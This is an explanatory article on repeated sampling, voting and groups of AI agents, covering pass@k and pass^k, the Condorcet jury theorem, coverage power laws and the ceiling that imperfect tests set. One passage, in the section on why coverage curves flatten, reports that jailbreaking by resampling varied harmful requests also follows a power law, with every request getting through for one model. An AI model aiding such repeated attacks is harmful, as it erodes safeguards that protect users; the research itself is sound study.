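# Repeated Attempts and Groups of Weaker AI Agents: When They Match Stronger Models or People

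## What repeated attempts, voting and teams can change

Repeated sampling means running an AI model several times on the same task and using more than one of the results. Developers do it to get working programs from models that often write broken ones, to make a model's answers to mathematics questions more consistent, and to find out how reliable a model is. In a related practice, several models, or several copies of one model, work together as agents, which are language models that act over many steps, for instance by running code or searching the web. Both practices raise the question of whether many tries, or many moderately capable agents, can do what one try by one agent cannot.

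*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes from human-level to superhuman AI, argues that running more copies of a system doesn't make each copy more intelligent, but that a large organisation of copies could be far more capable than any member. The survey also warns that no amount of computing power makes brute-force search work in chess or almost any other domain beyond toy problems. The number of attempts or agents is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on how often a single attempt succeeds and how the results are combined.

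### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature increases the chance of drawing an unlikely token, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one. Drawing a different token early on can lead to a different solution.

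Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation in practice, although in theory it should. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of what remains to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order depends on how many requests the server handles in one batch, which changes with the number of other users. Agents vary further because their tools may respond differently or at different speeds from run to run.

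Many published improvements in agent scores are no bigger than the variation between runs, so a score from a single run per task can mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

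The variation helps anyone who can use several attempts, though, because a model that repeated itself exactly would gain nothing from a second try. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their smaller models did best at temperature 0.2 when it had one attempt, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred attempts and only one had to work.

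### Four ways to use several attempts

An attempt, or sample, is one independent run of a model or agent on a task. Suppose eleven of them are on the table.

One option is to keep any attempt that succeeds. This requires a verifier to judge the attempts, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a scoring program or another model. Making N attempts and keeping the one the verifier scores highest is called best-of-N. The result depends on the verifier, which may accept wrong work. Chen and colleagues tested their model Codex-S on HumanEval, their set of 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when they kept the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, and 77.5% when they kept any attempt that passed the benchmark's own tests. Most of the gain from a hundred attempts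 was therefore available only to someone who already had the tests, and a programmer asking for a new function often has none.

Without a verifier, a system can use a plurality vote, which selects the most common answer even if fewer than half of the attempts produced it. Voting suits multiple-choice questions and problems with a single final number, but not programs or essays, where two good attempts rarely match word for word.

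Numerical estimates can also be averaged. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, recall the standard example: in 1907 Francis Galton reported that visitors to a fair made widely scattered guesses at the weight of an ox, yet the median guess fell within 0.8% of the truth. If N estimates have independent random errors of variance σ² and all share a systematic bias b, the mean squared error of their average is

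b² + σ²/N

Averaging four times as many estimates halves the typical random error but does not change the bias. Averaging therefore helps when people's errors go in different directions, but does little when everyone guesses too high.

Finally, the agents can communicate. A team is a set of agents that exchange messages or divide the work while they run, unlike parallel agents, which work on the same task without communicating. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, notes that agents who never read one another's output are equivalent to the same number of independent attempts, however capable each agent is. It counts a group as collectively intelligent only if the group's result surpasses what its best member achieves alone. A group that beats only its average member is not worth running if someone can identify the best member and use it alone.

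### Counting successes: pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe a batch of k attempts. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of tasks on which at least one of the k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures consistency, as the share of tasks on which all k attempts are correct. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work like customer service, where an agent that handles a refund properly only once in eight attempts is of little use to a company. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the right behaviour every time.

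On a single task, let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that no attempt influences another. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. At k = 1 both equal p. As k grows, one climbs towards 1 and the other sinks towards 0, unless p is exactly 0 or 1.

A benchmark contains many tasks, each with its own p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's pass@k as the average of the formula over its tasks. Putting the average p into the formula gives a very different number. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with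 one run and 46% with 32. Had its chance been 29% on every problem, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the first to 1.5 for the last. On many problems the model's chance was zero or close to it, so extra runs helped little or not at all.

Uneven difficulty instead raises pass^k. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o (a 2024 model) succeeded about 61% of the time on one try and about 25% of the time on all eight tries. If its chance had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight tries only 2% of the time. GPT-4o evidently could do some tasks almost every time and rarely finished others. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another benchmark for agents, treats a wide gap between the two measures as a sign that a model can do a task sometimes but not consistently.

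In practice nobody knows p and must estimate pass@k from a sample. The obvious method is to measure the success rate and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues showed that this is biased. They instead make n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose all k from the n − c failures. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of these choices that contain no success, so one minus the fraction is the share that contain at least one. Similarly, C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the share in which all k attempts succeed, which is the estimate of pass^k.

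A small example shows the bias. Let p be 0.5 and make two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. For these three outcomes, the obvious method gives 0, 0.75 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.625. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.75. The difference nearly vanishes when there are many attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, calculates a pass@10 of about 0.94 from 50 successes in 200 attempts, which is the obvious method's result. The estimator gives 0.948.

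The estimator cannot produce a value for pass@1000 from 200 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues also note that the formulas assume every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. An agent that reads the error message from its last failure before trying again does not meet that assumption, and neither does a team whose members talk to each other.

### One agent, three verdicts

If an agent has a 0.3 probability of answering a two-option question correctly and makes eleven independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7^11, or 98%. The chance that a majority (six or more) are right is about 8%, and the chance that all eleven are right is 0.3^11, or about two in a million. The table adds two better agents for comparison.

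| Outcome of eleven attempts | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Majority right | 8% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| All eleven right | 2 in a million | 0.4% | 31% |

The weakest agent looks excellent by coverage, almost indistinguishable from the other two, but useless by majority vote or consistency. All the figures are correct, but they apply to different situations. Coverage is the relevant measure for someone with a perfect verifier, who would end up with the right answer 98% of the time.

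On a two-option question, however, that 98% is no evidence of skill. Tossing a coin for each attempt would reach 99.95%, and if a verifier can recognise the right option, an agent adds little by proposing it. High coverage becomes evidence of skill when wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, as with computer programs and mathematical proofs, where random guessing would almost never produce a correct attempt.

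### The Condorcet jury theorem

Voting has a mathematical theory much older than computers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the founding result in 1785. In the modern statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group decides by majority between two options, one of them correct, under two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
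- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

Under these conditions, the probability of a correct majority rises toward 1 as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties). By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes tends toward p as the group grows, and if p is above one half, that share is a majority. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, which is why the agent above dropped from 30% to 8% with eleven votes.

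A majority vote's accuracy can rise slowly as voters are added. With p = 0.6, eleven voters reach 75%, a gain of fifteen points for eleven times the expense. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group size needed to exceed 80%: 17 voters at p = 0.6, 71 at p = 0.55, 1,771 at p = 0.51 and 7,083 at p = 0.505. The encyclopedia describes this convergence as fast, which is fair for an electorate of millions but less so for someone paying for every vote. With a perfect verifier, two attempts at p = 0.6 succeed 84% of the time.

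The independence condition is harder to meet. Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, since they may rely on the same misleading evidence or share the same habits of thought. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the theorem's conclusion that large groups are nearly infallible.

Fortuna and Bertalanič treat attempts by copies of one model as independent once the question is fixed, but p differs from question to question. A model might have p = 0.8 on half of a set of two-option questions and p = 0.4 on the other half. Its average p is 0.6, but a majority vote over eleven attempts would be right on only about 62% of the questions, compared with the 75% that the theorem gives for p = 0.6. With a thousand attempts, accuracy would fall to about 50%, because the majority would be right on nearly all of the easier questions and wrong on nearly all of the harder ones.

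When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win without a majority, as long as it is the most common one. Plurality voting over repeated attempts by an agent that is right 30% of the time can therefore reliably pick the correct answer if the agent's mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers. If one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

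### Which humans?

Claims that AI matches "human performance" rest on at least four different baselines.

An untrained person is someone with ordinary schooling and no special preparation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for general use, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An AI system's score can be compared with the distribution of theirs.

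An average professional is in the middle of the range of people with the relevant skill, and a top expert is near the top. According to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the "Levels of AGI" scale puts "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The word "expert" alone is too vague to be much use. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, developers should report the number of participants, how they recruited them and the participants' exact areas of expertise.

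An aggregated crowd is a group of people whose answers are combined, either by a vote or by a median, as with Galton's guesses of an ox's weight. It is easy to confuse with a looser measure, equivalent to pass@k, that gives humans credit for a task if any one of them solved it.

A group's pooled score can be much higher than its members' individual scores. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles that were long easier for people than for AI systems. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 members of the public, working alone on candidate puzzles, succeeded in 62% of their attempts. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who tried it. That 100% is partly a result of how the designers selected the puzzles. But *H-ARC* (2024) found a similar result on the earlier version of the test, where 98.8% of the puzzles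 were solved by at least one of about ten randomly assigned people, with three tries each.

Expert baselines can also reflect the best of several attempts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing research experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the subjects, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as its expert baseline. An AI system that scores below this baseline may still have done better than most of the individual researchers.

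Whether humans or the model won one mathematics contest depends on how the human teams are scored. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which about forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best models on the benchmark, solved 22%. But 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. Epoch AI likens this figure to pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. The model had one attempt at each problem, so a like-for-like comparison with the 35% would have given it eight.

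## Thousands of attempts at programs and proofs

In 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of several hundred problems. The title of their paper, *Large Language Monkeys*, refers to the infinite monkey theorem, according to which a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random for ever will almost surely type the works of Shakespeare. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve nearly every problem. The researchers wanted to know how much coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, rises with an affordable number of attempts. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, had already sampled on this scale and was still improving at a million attempts per problem, but the 2024 study measured the effect across many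 models and several kinds of task.

### The experiment

The study used five benchmarks. GSM8K and the harder MATH contain math word problems with one final answer, and the team drew 128 problems from each. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 statements to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The team also used 140 programming-contest problems from CodeContests, each with test cases hidden from the model. SWE-bench Lite has 300 bug reports and requests from real software projects. A solution is an edit to the project's code that passes its unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

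Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), made 10,000 attempts at every problem in the first four benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite involves more text than these models could take in, so the team used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for that benchmark. It had software for searching and editing code and made 250 attempts at each issue. Each attempt was a full session of searching and editing, with no information from the other sessions.

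The share of SWE-bench Lite problems solved by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt. GPT-4o beat the three Llama and DeepSeek models on every task when each model had one attempt, but with enough attempts all three of those models passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

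Much smaller models gained even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

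The 57% may include some lucky guesses, because the answer to a word problem is often a small whole number, and ten thousand attempts can hit many of those by chance. The team read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K solutions that had the right final answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. That check covered only one model and the easier benchmark. It also turned up a problem, about a father betting on horse races, with a wrong official answer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so the problem counted as its only failure on GSM8K. The smaller model sometimes gave it and was marked correct.

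### What the attempts cost

Brown and colleagues compared DeepSeek's model with two stronger models on SWE-bench Lite, using the same search-and-edit software for each. At mid-2024 prices, an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost less than a tenth as much as one with either stronger model, so several attempts with it could still cost less than a single attempt with either of the others.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost for all 300 issues |
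|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts by DeepSeek's weaker model solved more issues than one attempt by either stronger model, for less than a third of the price. However, the comparison favors DeepSeek's model, because it counts an issue as solved if any of the five edits passes the benchmark's tests and leaves out the cost of finding that edit.

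Running many attempts at one prompt also takes less computing than serving the same number of unrelated requests, because the computer can reuse its work on the shared text. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the 2024 study, describes one such method, which processes up to ten times as much text in the same time.

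### Proofs, programs and word problems

With proofs, coverage is the same as performance. If Lean accepts one of 10,000 attempts, the user has a proof and can discard the other 9,999 without reading them.

Correct programs can be reliably picked out from many attempts only when good tests already exist. Someone translating a program into another language can run both versions and compare the outputs. On SWE-bench, the model doesn't see the tests that decide its score. The 2024 study counts the 56% as a gain in real performance, but it is an upper limit for a developer who has only the bug report. Brown's thesis acknowledges this limit and adds a way of choosing among ten candidate edits, which closes about half of the gap between one attempt and full coverage. Tests can also accept wrong programs, which makes the measured coverage too high.

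Word problems have no such checker, and most of the gain from extra attempts is lost. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The team tried selecting answers by plurality vote, by reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range of attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy. Adding votes doesn't help when the correct answer turns up only once in a thousand attempts.

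### Why the curve flattens

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. At p = 0.5, all ten of ten attempts fail only about 0.1% of the time. Coverage over a whole benchmark, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rises far more slowly.

Suppose that p = 0.5 on half of the problems and p = 0 on the other half. Ten attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is about 50%, and further attempts leave it there. The simple formula, applied to the average p of 0.25, gives 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of how the length of a model's reasoning affects its success, traces this overestimate to Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. With ten attempts, raising p from 0 to 0.25 lifts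 the chance of success from 0 to 94%, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 adds less than six points, so the impossible problems lower coverage far more than the easier ones raise it.

Real benchmarks usually have a spread of difficulties instead of two groups. Brown and colleagues found that on most of them coverage c follows a curve of the form

c ≈ exp(−B·k^(−a))

where B and a are positive numbers fitted to each model and benchmark. Equivalently, −log c is a power law in k. When coverage is high, −log c is almost equal to the unsolved share 1 − c, so the unsolved share also falls as a power law.

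Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential decline on every problem can add up to a power law. Let f(p) be the density of problems with success probability p. The average failure after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is negligible unless p is close to zero, and there it is nearly e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density is C·p^(a−1), for some constant C. The average failure becomes

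∫ C·p^(a−1)·e^(−kp) dp

Now substitute x = kp. The factor p^(a−1) dp turns into k^(−a)·x^(a−1) dx, and the result is

C·k^(−a) · ∫ x^(a−1)·e^(−x) dx = C·Γ(a)·k^(−a)

The last integral doesn't depend on k. It is the gamma function Γ(a), so the average failure is proportional to k^(−a).

A rougher argument gives the same result. After k attempts, the model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore about the share of problems with p under 1/k, which for this density is proportional to (1/k)^a.

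If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, then a = 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9% of the problems unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every problem had the average p of 0.5. When a is smaller, more of the problems are very hard and the success rate rises more slowly with additional attempts. Halving the average failure rate takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is twice as many at a = 1, four times at a = 0.5, and about a thousand times at a = 0.1.

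Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires this kind of density near zero. Their data were consistent with this. On each of 128 MATH problems, the Pythia models' failure rate fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law. They found the same pattern in attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules by varying a harmful request. The exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose average resistance fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests got through within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard cases to slow the average decline.

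A benchmark has a finite number of problems, so the power law can hold only over a limited range of k. Beyond that range, coverage either levels off below 100% because some problems have p = 0, or approaches 100% exponentially at a rate set by the hardest problem. Schaeffer and colleagues guess that power laws are common anyway because benchmark designers aim for a wide spread of difficulty and because researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern.

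The fitted curves also show how many attempts a small model needs to match one attempt by a larger model. Brown and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean proofs, but almost always lower coverage on CodeContests. On MATH, Brown's thesis gives B = 1.33 and a = 0.43 for the small model and B = 0.75 for the large one, so the large model's single-attempt coverage is exp(−0.75), or 47%. The small model's curve reaches 47% after about four attempts. On CodeContests, B = 3.88 and a = 0.11 for the small model and B = 2.52 for the large one, so the small model needs roughly fifty attempts to match one by the large model. An attempt by the large model takes about nine times the computation, so matching it with the small model takes less computation on MATH but more on CodeContests.

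### Predicting coverage from few attempts

Ten thousand attempts per problem are expensive, and a developer may want to know what would happen with a million. The exact formula is little help because it requires the value of p for every problem. If p is 0.001, a hundred attempts will probably all fail, for a measured success rate of zero. Using zero as p in the formula gives the model no chance of ever solving the problem, although 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a solution.

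Brown's thesis instead extends the fitted curve, using 1,000 attempts per problem to predict coverage at 10,000. The mean error is 2.53% without the Lean proofs, which the curve fits badly, and 3.84% with them.

Kazdan and colleagues worked with far less data, a total of 10,000 attempts for a whole benchmark of 100 to 200 problems. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of coverage and k then did badly, sometimes predicting coverage above 100%. They explain that the fitting method assumes independent measurements, but the estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on all come from the same attempts. Some estimates are also much noisier than others, and the slope at small k may differ from the slope at large k.

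Their alternative is to estimate how difficulty is distributed, and it has three steps:

- Assume that p varies across problems according to a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1).
- Choose the a and b that make the observed numbers of successes and failures most likely.
- Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, for whatever k is of interest.

This density behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, so the fitted a is the exponent of the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues had already fitted a similar distribution, but they first sorted the measured success rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues, whose team shares several members with theirs, found that this binned fit consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

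They also changed which problems get the attempts. The next attempt always goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems don't need precise estimates of p, because at large k the model will solve them whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. Across the models and benchmarks they tried, the combined method's estimates came closest to the true coverage measured with 10,000 attempts per problem. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the choice of problems, and the best evidence for its contribution is from simulated data.

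The method assumes that p is above zero on every problem, because a beta distribution gives no probability to exactly zero. Its predicted coverage therefore always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even for a benchmark like the one above, where half the problems are impossible. A few hundred failures cannot show whether p is zero or one in a million. Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below one in 10,000, and they point out that AI companies may need predictions for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger. They add that companies can also collect more samples, and that fitting a power law directly may then work well enough.

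### Better-trained models gain more from each attempt

Brown and colleagues noticed that the coverage curves of models from one family look like the same curve shifted sideways along a logarithmic axis. If the match were exact, a smaller model would always need the same multiple of a larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage, and all models in the family would share the same exponent a. The two Llama models nearly do, with 0.43 and 0.46 on MATH, but Brown's thesis gives 0.18 for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and 0.35 for the largest, with 12 billion. Doubling the attempts therefore reduces −log c by about 12% for the smallest Pythia model and 22% for the largest.

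Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found the same tendency in models that they trained themselves at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters. Their evidence is the more valuable because Schaeffer and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues both drew on the attempts that the 2024 study had collected. For pass@k on programming problems, they propose

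log(−log pass@k) = r + s·log C + t·log k + u·(log C)·(log k)

where C is the computation spent on training and r, s, t and u are fitted numbers. The slope with respect to log k is t + u·log C, so it changes with training, and in their data it is steeper for models with more training. They fitted the formula to the smaller training runs and to at most 32 attempts. On HumanEval, its predictions for the remaining runs and larger k were off by 2.8 percentage points on average.

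The last term also means that the benefit of training depends on k. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured this on GSM8K with Pythia models at many stages of training. They modelled −log pass@k as a constant plus a power of training computation. With one attempt, the constant was about 2, so coverage would stay below e^(−2), or about 14%, however long training went on. The constant vanished by about a hundred attempts, and the exponent rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with ten thousand. The 14% ceiling applies only to Pythia and its training data. On 84 of its 128 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the right answer in at least three-quarters of its attempts.

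Many attempts by a weak model can therefore match one attempt by a strong model, but these results give no reason to expect the weak model to catch up when both get the same number of attempts. Training can also raise p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which reduces the need for repeated attempts.

### Single-attempt scores in 2026

DeepSeek's 2024 model scored 56% on SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. That lead had nearly disappeared by the time of Brown's thesis in 2025, when the best single-attempt score was 55%.

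Current models score far above both figures. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of tasks with one attempt each, as of September 1, 2026, in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which ranks models on 500 human-checked tasks from the wider SWE-bench collection. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores are so close to the maximum. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 88.8% for about one cent per task. In 2024, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek's model cost a total of 3.6 cents and solved 29.6% of issues, though on a different selection of tasks.

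Some of the 97% may reflect familiarity with the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also warned that benchmark material had leaked into training data, which could help a model produce the particular solution that a faulty test requires.

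Harder benchmarks leave more room for repeated attempts to raise scores. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that the best model on Senior SWE-Bench, again Claude Opus 5, passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks with a single attempt. In November, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) listed a top score of 61.5% on the benchmark of that name among models tested with identical software. Its separate list of vendors' results gave 89.9% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

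## What happens when the tests are imperfect

Unit tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. This is a false positive, and sampling until a program passes gives the model many chances to produce one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much of the gain from repeated attempts remains after a more thorough check of the accepted programs.

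### Accepting with one set of tests, grading with another

The study used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Other researchers had extended both with many more tests to make HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to decide which programs to accept and the extended tests to check whether those programs were correct. They dropped problems with faulty or conflicting tests, which left 150 from HumanEval+ and 321 from MBPP+. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval+ problem and 50 for each MBPP+ problem. The models ranged from small open ones, such as CodeGen, Vicuna and Code Llama, to GPT-4o, and included Meta's Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command families.

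One exercise is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program written by CodeGen did that but also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. For many of the weaker models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts would let them match it. Much of the effect came from coding problems that had poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

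### The ceiling

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, that correct programs always pass the tests, and that wrong ones pass with probability f. An attempt then passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)·f, and the probability that a passing program is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Every new attempt has the same p and f as the one before, so a program that passes on the thousandth try is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of ending up with a correct program after k attempts as the product of the two factors:

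(p / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The table applies this to two models when f = 0.1.

| Attempts | p = 0.3: at least one correct | p = 0.3: chosen program correct | p = 0.05: at least one correct | p = 0.05: chosen program correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99% | 81% | 99% | 34% |
| No limit | 100% | 81% | 100% | 34% |

Neither model matches a strong model that is right 90% of the time on one try. To do so, the first model would need tests that pass fewer than 4.8% of its wrong programs, and the second would need tests that pass fewer than 0.6%.

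The ceiling hardly matters when there are few attempts and the tests are good. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce the success rate by at most k·f, where k is the number of attempts and f is the false positive rate. With ten attempts and f = 0.001, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

### Why weaker models have more false positives

"False positive rate" can mean either f, the chance that a wrong program passes, or the share of passing programs that are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that this share is higher for weaker models. The formula predicts this even if the tests are equally strict for every model. At f = 0.1, 19% of passing programs are wrong when p = 0.3, and 66% are wrong when p = 0.05.

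Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models also understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. But Iyengar later found, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, that f rises with the ability of the model writing the programs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same when language models judged answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, where weak models' mistakes were easier to detect. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Google models, Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the difference in their accuracy shrank by 75.7%.

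Each mistake a weaker model makes is therefore, if anything, easier to catch. But it makes so many more mistakes that a larger share of its programs that pass the tests can still be wrong.

### When a wrong program does damage

If accepting a wrong program does no harm, extra attempts never hurt. But a bug that reaches users may do more harm than a working program does good. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for an accepted correct program, subtracted a penalty for an accepted wrong one, and gave zero if nothing passed within K attempts. They treated computation as free. With a penalty of four points, the best K was five or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared.

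The best K is low because problems differ in difficulty. In the study's simplified model, which uses figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), and f = 0.25. With a penalty of one point, an attempt at an easy problem gains 0.84 points on average. An attempt at a hard problem loses 0.09 on average, because it produces a wrong program that passes the tests 22% of the time and a correct program only 13% of the time.

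Nobody knows in advance which problems are hard, but the easy ones soon get an accepted program. Hard problems make up 83% of those still without one after one attempt, and 97% after two. On average, a second attempt is still worth making but a third is not. With a penalty of ten points, even the first attempt loses points on average, so the best K is zero. The same was true of almost every model in the study.

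The best K was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially when the penalty was small, because their share of false positives rose much more slowly with K. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these families differed.

### Stronger tests and proof checkers

The most direct way to raise the ceiling is to reduce f. A proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, so the ceiling is close to 100% for any p above zero. If it rejects some valid proofs, the model only needs more attempts. The study's conclusion therefore does not apply to formal proofs, as Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge.

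For programs, someone has to write better tests. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes adding random inputs as inefficient and instead trains an agent to find inputs that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

The 2024 study used tests written by people, so it did not show what happens when a language model writes them. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case where model-written tests work badly. They added a misleading sentence to each problem description without changing the task or its hidden tests. A model then wrote 64 programs per problem, and the system used model-written tests to choose one.

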